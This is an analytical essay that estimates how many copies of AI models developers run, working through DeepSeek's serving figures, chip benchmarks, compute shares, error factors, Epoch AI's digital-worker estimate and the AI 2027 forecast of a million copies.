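These are daily averages. At its peak, DeepSeek used 278 servers, which would mean around 110,000 sessions if each server was equally busy.

DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other. It uses some servers to process input and others to generate output, with average rates per server of 73,700 input tokens a second and 14,800 output tokens a second. At those rates, its 608 billion input tokens would have occupied about 95 servers and its output about 131, or about 227 in total before rounding. No outsider has audited the figures, but a replication makes them believable. SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale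 Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens a second per server of eight H100s, with inputs of 2,000 tokens.

Because of this split, the number of sessions per chip depends on which chips are counted. Dividing by only the chips that were generating text gives 84 to 93 sessions per chip, compared with about 50 when dividing by all the chips. An analyst who applied the higher figure to a company's whole stock would overestimate its sessions by about 70%.

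An 80 GB chip also has enough memory to hold the caches for 88 sessions. The average cache held 4,989 tokens, or about 0.35 GB at DeepSeek-V3's rate, so 88 sessions would need 31 GB.

The remaining weakness is that DeepSeek doesn't specify how it averaged its output speed. Suppose 50 sessions run at 10 tokens a second and 50 at 40, for a total of 2,500 tokens a second. Averaging over sessions gives 25 tokens a second, and dividing 2,500 by 25 gives the correct count of 100 sessions. Averaging over tokens gives 34, because the fast sessions produce most of the tokens, and dividing by 34 gives only 74 sessions. If DeepSeek averaged over tokens and speeds varied a lot, the true number of sessions was higher than 97,000.

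### Agents and workers

A session ends when the model stops writing, but an agent continues while it runs a program or waits for an answer. If agents generate text a fifth of the time, five of them need only one session on average. But some agents start several "subagents" in parallel, each with its own session.

The number of human workers that the output could replace depends on how many tokens the model needs for an hour's worth of human work:

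worker equivalents = output tokens per day ÷ (tokens per hour of human work × 8 hours)

Applied to DeepSeek's 1,814 chips, with invented assumptions for the last two rows, the four meanings give very different numbers:

| Meaning | Number | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Replicas generating text | about 7 | |
| Sessions | 88,000–97,000 | |
| Agents | 440,000–490,000 | Each generates text a fifth of the time |
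| Worker equivalents | 21,000–210,000 | An hour of human work takes 100,000 to 1 million tokens |

There are so few replicas because DeepSeek spread each text-generating replica over 18 servers, or 144 chips. About 24 more replicas, on four servers each, processed input. The worker row assumes that all the output went into work of usable quality, which can't be true of a service that also answers casual questions.

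The agent row is probably much too high as well, because agent sessions involve far more text than chats. SemiAnalysis tests chips with recordings of real coding agents, in which the median input is 140,000 tokens, 28 times DeepSeek's average cache. The memory that held 88 of DeepSeek's sessions would hold about three sessions of that length. Operators can move an idle agent's cache to the server's ordinary memory or to disk, but they must move it back before the agent can continue.

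Measuring agents directly avoids some of this guesswork. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays coding agents' work, including the pauses, and measures how many agents a system can serve without becoming too slow. According to Daniel Vaughan's *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (2026), a rack of 72 B300s served 57.5 agents per chip, while an H200 system served 1.4 per chip.

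Vaughan gives the benchmark's headline figure for the B300 rack as 61,354 agents per megawatt, but applying this to a data centre's total power would overstate how many agents it can serve. At 57.5 agents per chip, the figure implies about 940 watts per chip. The chip alone can draw 1,400 watts, so the figure can't include all the power a data centre uses. A B300 needs 2,935 watts with its server, networking and cooling, so a one-megawatt site would serve about 20,000 agents, a third of the headline figure.

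### How much the chip, speed and software matter

SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark called InferenceX, which measures how many tokens per second a chip can handle at a given speed per session. SemiAnalysis publishes the settings and full logs of every run, so others can check them. The next table combines SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* with SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300*. Both tests used 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output:

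| Tokens per second per session | H100: tokens per second per chip | B300: tokens per second per chip | B300 ÷ H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 116 | 2,207 | 19 |
| 50 | 74 | 1,779 | 24 |
| 75 | 50 | 1,457 | 29 |
| 100 | 26 | 1,221 | 48 |

When speed and text length are the same, the ratio of tokens is also the ratio of sessions. So a B300 can run 19 to 48 times as many sessions of this model as an H100, although it counts as only about 2.5 H100-equivalents. An analyst who measured sessions on an H100 and multiplied by H100-equivalents would underestimate the sessions a company could run on B300s by a factor of 8 to 19.

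Memory explains part of the gap. At one byte per parameter, R1's weights take 671 GB, slightly more than eight H100s can hold. Spreading the weights over 16 H100s leaves 38 GB per chip for caches, compared with 204 GB per chip on eight B300s. Software probably explains some of the gap too, since the B300 tests continued until July 2026 and the H100 tests ended in February.

The figures in the table shouldn't go straight into the session formula because they appear to include input tokens. SemiAnalysis uses them to calculate a price per million "total tokens". With eight input tokens for every output token, only a ninth of the total is output. At 30 output tokens a second per session, a B300 would then run about 8 sessions, rather than the 74 you get by dividing 2,207 by 30.

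Text length also has a large effect on how many sessions a chip can run at once. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B200 vs H200* reports 2,701 tokens a second per B200 when each session generates 59 tokens a second, with inputs and outputs of 1,000 tokens each. If half of the 2,701 tokens are output, the chip runs about 23 sessions. With 8,000-token inputs, the newer B300 would run only about three at that speed, mostly because each reply requires processing much more input.

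How chips are connected can affect throughput more than which chip is used. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs MI325X* reports 6,529 tokens a second per chip at a speed of 49 for a rack that links 72 chips of the B200 generation. That is 3.7 times the result for the newer B300 at nearly the same speed.

Speed has the widest range. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, raising the speed of each session from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's total output from 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. Because each session also ran about ten times as fast, the number of sessions per chip fell about 300-fold. At the extreme, software called TileRT uses a whole server of eight B200s to generate text for a single session. Xiaomi and Z.ai sell fast versions of their models that run on TileRT, so some commercial chips each run an eighth of a session.

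Software updates can change this number within weeks. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX* shows AMD's MI355X chip going from 20 to 2,256 tokens a second on DeepSeek V4 Pro in 26 days. Each session also sped up, from 2.4 to 9.4 tokens a second, so the same hardware ran about 29 times as many sessions at once. The earlier figure came from a first working version of the software, and mature software has less room to improve.

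Benchmarks can also underestimate what a skilled operator achieves. DeepSeek handled about 2,800 tokens a second per H800 in February 2025, not counting input it had already processed and stored. The best H100 result in InferenceX a year later was 1,376, even though the benchmark had a smaller share of output tokens, which take more work than input tokens. DeepSeek had tuned its software for one architecture and spread each replica over far more chips than most operators use.

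## Estimating the number of deployed copies of a model

To estimate how many copies of a model a developer is running, an analyst can start with the developer's chips, narrow them down to those that serve the model, and work out how much text they produce:

sessions = chips × share used for inference × share serving this model × output per chip × load ÷ speed per session

Output per chip is the number of tokens per second that a chip generates when fully busy, and load is the average fraction of that output that the chip produces. The formula gives the number of sessions, not replicas or agents.

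Take OpenAI at the end of 2025. Its estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents come to roughly 1.1 million physical chips, if it had about 1.5 Hopper chips for every Blackwell, as Epoch AI assumes. The inference share below is based on press reports, and the other four inputs are guesses chosen for illustration:

- 1.1 million chips × 50% for inference = 550,000
- × 50% for the main model = 275,000
- × 600 tokens per second per chip = 165 million tokens per second
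- × 70% load = 116 million
- ÷ 50 tokens per second per session = 2.3 million sessions

### How developers divide their chips

The best recent figures for the share of compute used for inference come from Anthropic's S-1, its IPO prospectus. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Tom's Hardware calculates that serving paying customers took at most 27% of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. Free use took up to another 7%. The remaining two-thirds or more went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

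OpenAI's serving share went the other way:

| Developer and period | Research and training | Serving | Serving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | not given | not given | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | up to $3.0 billion, with free use | up to 34% |

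The older figures are less reliable. OpenAI's 2024 spending comes from investor documents in which the last quarter was only a projection, and Epoch AI had to guess how many years OpenAI was spreading its research costs over. Epoch AI derived Anthropic's $2.7 billion for 2025 from a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue. OpenAI's 2025 split, which Epoch AI describes as roughly even, is also based on reported figures.

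These shares change fast enough that an outdated one can cause large errors. Using OpenAI's 2024 share for 2025 would have underestimated its inference chips by almost half, and using Anthropic's early 2025 share for early 2026 would have overestimated Anthropic's inference chips by about 60%.

The serving share also leaves out copies that work inside the company. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) projected that a leading developer would use 28% of its computing power to serve customers in 2026, close to Anthropic's actual figure. Dean expected another 20% to go to generating training data, 4% to automating research and 2% to monitoring other models' output. All of these uses involve running a model, so the share could be 28% or 54%, depending on which copies count as deployed.

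### The model's share, output and load

Developers don't publish how they divide their inference chips between models. Anthropic, for example, released both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 in September 2026, and customers don't all switch from older models at once. A central guess that one model uses 50% of the chips, with an error of a factor of two, covers 25% to 100%, which barely narrows the possible range.

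Output per chip trades off against speed per session, so the two have to be considered together. The example's 600 tokens per second per chip and 50 per session imply 12 sessions per chip. The measurements of DeepSeek's architecture in the previous section ranged from about 3 to about 50 sessions per chip, with differences in hardware, speed and text length. Twelve is roughly the geometric mean of that range, and the true number could be about four times higher or lower.

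Rated computing power does little to narrow down the number of deployed copies. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, uses Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many agent requests a chip can handle at once. Each request in the index has 262,000 tokens of stored text and adds about 1,000 new ones. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a GB300 (a version of Nvidia's B300) counts as eight H200s on this index, though its lead in rated 8-bit performance is much smaller. When Epoch tested the index on Kimi K3, the GB300's actual output was only about half the predicted level, even though both the chip and the AI model were known.

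The evidence on load is better, at least for 2026. Anthropic says that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available computing power, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Chips in such short supply are unlikely to be idle most of the time. On the day for which DeepSeek published figures, its average server use was 82% of its peak. A range of 50% to 100% seems reasonable for load, or 71% give or take a factor of 1.4.

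### How the errors combine

Because the chain multiplies its inputs, it is easiest to express each error as a factor. An error factor of 1.3 for chips means that the true number could be 1.3 times higher or lower. Suppose the factors are 1.3 for chips, 1.5 for the inference share, 2 for the model's share, 3 for output per chip and 2 for load. If the errors are independent, their logarithms combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

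√(0.26² + 0.41² + 0.69² + 1.10² + 0.69²) = 1.55

Reversing the logarithm gives a combined factor of e^1.55, or about 4.7. For the OpenAI example, the range would be about 490,000 to 11 million sessions. Multiplying all five factors would give 23, but that assumes every error goes in the same direction.

Most of these factors fit the evidence, but two need changing. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for chips correspond to a factor of 1.3 for OpenAI, 1.4 for Anthropic and 1.6 for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab. A factor of 1.5 for the inference share is about right when the figure for a developer is recent, but too small when it is a year old. The factor for load can be lowered to 1.4.

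The factor of 3 for output is too small. Sessions per chip could vary fourfold either way even for a model whose design is public, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish theirs. Epoch AI's guess for GPT-5 was 50 to 300 billion active parameters (the ones a model uses for each token), which adds a factor of about 2.4. Together these make about 5:

| Input | Initial factor | Share of variance | Revised factor | Share of variance |
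|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.3 | 3% | 1.3 | 2% |
| Inference share | 1.5 | 7% | 1.5 | 5% |
| Model's share | 2 | 20% | 2 | 14% |
| Output per chip and speed | 3 | 50% | 5 | 76% |
| Load | 2 | 20% | 1.4 | 3% |
| Combined | 4.7 | | 6.4 | |

With the revised factors, OpenAI's main model could have had from about 360,000 to 15 million sessions. Knowing the exact number of chips would reduce the combined factor only from 6.4 to 6.2, while knowing the number of sessions per chip would reduce it to 2.5.

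The chip count has become harder to estimate. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At the 2024 price of $1.95 an hour, that would rent 2.3 million H100-equivalents for the quarter. At the $4.50 Google agreed to pay SpaceX, it would rent only 1 million. But even if the factor for chips rose to 1.5, the combined factor would rise only to 6.5.

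### Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy by comparing the number of tokens OpenAI's models generate in a day with the number a person handles in a working day.

Epoch estimated the tokens in two ways. The first started from hardware:

- OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and 44% of them, or 480,000, ran models for users.
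- At 5–30% of their rated speed, they could do about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day.
- GPT-5 needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

The second method started from usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier, and Epoch projected about 4 billion by September. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus 25% for software that calls the models directly, 4 billion messages a day implies 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining both methods gave a median of 19 trillion.

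The agreement is encouraging because the second method doesn't use a chip count. But the average message length is a guess, and doubling it would double the result. Epoch also compared its figure with the 980 trillion tokens Google's models reportedly processed in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day. If Google's total includes input tokens, the comparison is weaker than it appears. Only 22% of DeepSeek's tokens were output, and at that share Google's output would have been about 7 trillion a day.

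To convert tokens into workers, Epoch again used two methods:

| Basis | Tokens per eight-hour day | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| A person thinks at 380 words a minute | 240,000 | 80 million |
| GPT-5 needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens for an hour of human work | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4–24 million |

The second row uses software tasks that METR, a research organisation, has timed people doing. This row is the better basis because it measures what the model needs to finish a job, whereas the first row depends on the assumption that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought. But software tasks are only one kind of work, and Epoch points out that GPT-5 can translate text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would imply.

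Epoch's combined median was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The interval extends a factor of 27 either side of its geometric midpoint, which makes it far wider than the interval for the number of sessions. Much of the extra uncertainty comes from converting tokens into work.

Some earlier estimates of the number of digital workers divided a developer's computing power by that of a human brain. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day would equal only about 116,000 workers. Epoch calls this around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only about 60 times 116,000.

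The 7 million figure counts worker equivalents, and only for tasks that the models can already do. OpenAI couldn't have replaced 7 million employees, because most jobs include tasks that GPT-5 couldn't do no matter how many tokens it used. The figure also differs from the number of copies running at once. At 50 tokens per second each, about 4.4 million simultaneous sessions would produce 19 trillion tokens a day.

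### The million copies in AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems automate AI research during 2027. Dean forecast that by the end of 2027 a leading developer could use 6% of its computing power to run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent model at 50 times human thinking speed.

He assumed that the developer would have 15 million H100-equivalents, which makes the 6% about 1 million. They would mostly take the form of 10,000 specialised chips, each with 17.8 terabytes of memory. To show the trade-off between copies and speed, Dean worked through a model with 10 trillion parameters:

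- The weights take 5 terabytes, and he reserves 1.8 for other purposes, leaving 11 for caches.
- A session of 20,000 tokens needs 25 gigabytes of cache, so 440 fit on one chip.
- To generate a token for every session, the chip reads 16 terabytes. At 720 terabytes a second, each session gets 45 tokens per second.

A thousand such chips could therefore run 440,000 sessions at 45 tokens per second each. At the other extreme, spreading each replica over ten chips and limiting it to ten sessions would allow 1,000 sessions at 1,350 tokens per second each.

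Dean's forecasts lie between these extremes. For early 2027, he forecasts 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens per second on 4,000 chips. These figures are consistent if each replica uses four chips and runs 300 sessions. The four chips would read 12.5 terabytes per token at a combined 2,880 terabytes per second, which gives 230 tokens per second.

Dean's headline figure of a million copies at 50 times human speed doesn't match his detailed forecast for the end of the year, which is 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second. His summary equates 50 times human speed with 500 words per second, or about 670 tokens. A million copies at that speed would produce 2.6 times as much text as the copies in the detailed forecast.

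Dean counts each session as a copy, multiplying the number of replicas by the number of sessions each one runs. His 600,000 copies would generate 22 trillion tokens a day, only slightly more than Epoch AI attributed to OpenAI in 2025. By Epoch's two conversions, they would do the work of 2.8 million to 93 million people. Dean's 600,000 and Epoch's 7 million therefore correspond to similar amounts of text, though Dean assumes a far more capable model.

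Dean's hardware forecast has been close so far. He expected 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated about 20 million. His assumptions about serving seem less reliable. He allows 1.25 megabytes of cache per token, about 18 times as much as DeepSeek-V3 needs, but his sessions are only a seventh as long as the median input in SemiAnalysis's recordings of coding agents, so the two differences partly cancel out. Dean says this part of the forecast depends much more on the scenario's rapid progress than his chip projections do.

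### Tokens, revenue and agent counts

When a developer discloses how many tokens its models generate, an analyst can estimate the number of copies without first estimating the number of chips. In February 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was generating 100 billion words a day. That is about 133 billion tokens, or 31,000 sessions at 50 tokens per second. Timing a model's responses gives an estimate of its speed, so the main remaining uncertainties are the model's share of the tokens and, if the disclosure counts input tokens, the share that are output. With error factors of 2 for each share and 1.5 for speed, the combined factor is 2.9, less than half that of the full chain.

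The output share can be very small for agents, which resend their earlier text to the model at each step. OpenRouter, which routes requests to many developers' models, had a seven-day average of 7.3 trillion tokens from agents and 1.4 trillion from people as of August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. More than 85% of the agents' tokens were stored text that the models had already processed, so at most 1.1 trillion were new, and some of those were also input. Dividing all 7.3 trillion tokens by the output speed of one session would therefore overestimate the number of agent sessions more than sixfold.

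Revenue can stand in for a token disclosure:

output tokens = revenue from output ÷ price per token

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or $183 million a day. At $10 per million output tokens, the price Epoch AI used for GPT-5, that would buy 18 trillion tokens a day, equivalent to 4.2 million sessions running continuously at 50 tokens per second.

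The hardware could plausibly have supported that many. If Anthropic again spent 27% of its compute budget on serving, the $2.7 billion would have paid for 270,000 to 630,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the rental price. Each would have needed to run about 7 to 16 sessions.

But 4.2 million sessions is probably too high for paid use, because customers also pay for input. If input brought in half the revenue, the estimate would be 2.1 million. Subscriptions complicate the estimate, since a subscriber pays the same fee for heavy or light use. The method also leaves out free users and Anthropic's own agents.

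Anthropic gave a more direct count of some of those internal agents in September 2026, when it said that about 30,000 were running at once on one of its internal platforms. At the rates in the Artificial Analysis benchmark, 30,000 agents would need about 520 B300s or 21,000 H200s. Either would be less than 2% of the computing power Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The count is good evidence about that platform but only a minimum for the whole company. Many of the agents may also have been waiting for a program to finish, so the number of sessions was probably lower than 30,000.

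### What supplier data can rule out

Three of the inputs in the chain are fractions. The inference share, the model's share and the load can't exceed 100%, so setting all three to 100% gives an upper limit without any knowledge of how the developer runs its business. In the OpenAI example:

- 1.1 million chips × 12 sessions = 13 million sessions
- with 1.3 times as many chips and five times as many sessions per chip, 86 million

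A claim that OpenAI was running a billion sessions of its main model at the end of 2025 would therefore have been very hard to believe. The limit would be much higher for a small model, because a chip can run far more sessions of it.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI report that applies similar reasoning to the whole world. Epoch AI takes projected HBM shipments from 2025 through 2027, calculates how many GB300s that memory could supply, and multiplies by the number of agents each GB300 could run. It estimates that 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents could run at once, or billions with efficient open models.

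This range is the number of agents the hardware could support, and the actual number will be lower. Some of the chips will not yet be installed in a data centre at the end of 2027, and developers will use many of the others for training. If only 27% of the capacity served customers, as at Anthropic, the range would fall to 9–46 million agents. The range also looks narrow, because its top is only about five times its bottom, and sessions per chip varied by more than that for DeepSeek's architecture alone.

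### Models that anyone can download

An upper limit on the number of copies based on a developer's chips works only if the developer controls every copy. For a closed model such as GPT-5, the limit can also include chips that cloud partners use to serve the model. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, so the developer's chips no longer limit the number of copies.

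OpenAI used only about 10–15% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the five leading American developers together probably used less than half. The remaining hardware could in principle run open-weight models. The best of these have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Supplier data is more useful for estimating the number of copies of a large model than of a small one. Running DeepSeek-V3 at a useful speed normally requires a server with several AI chips, so the world's stock of those chips limits the number of copies, although an analyst can't tell what share of the stock is running DeepSeek-V3. A model with 13 billion parameters needs only about 13 gigabytes for its weights and fits on a good gaming card, which estimates of AI chip sales don't count. Its developer can't provide the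 number of copies either, because people who download the weights don't have to report how many they run.
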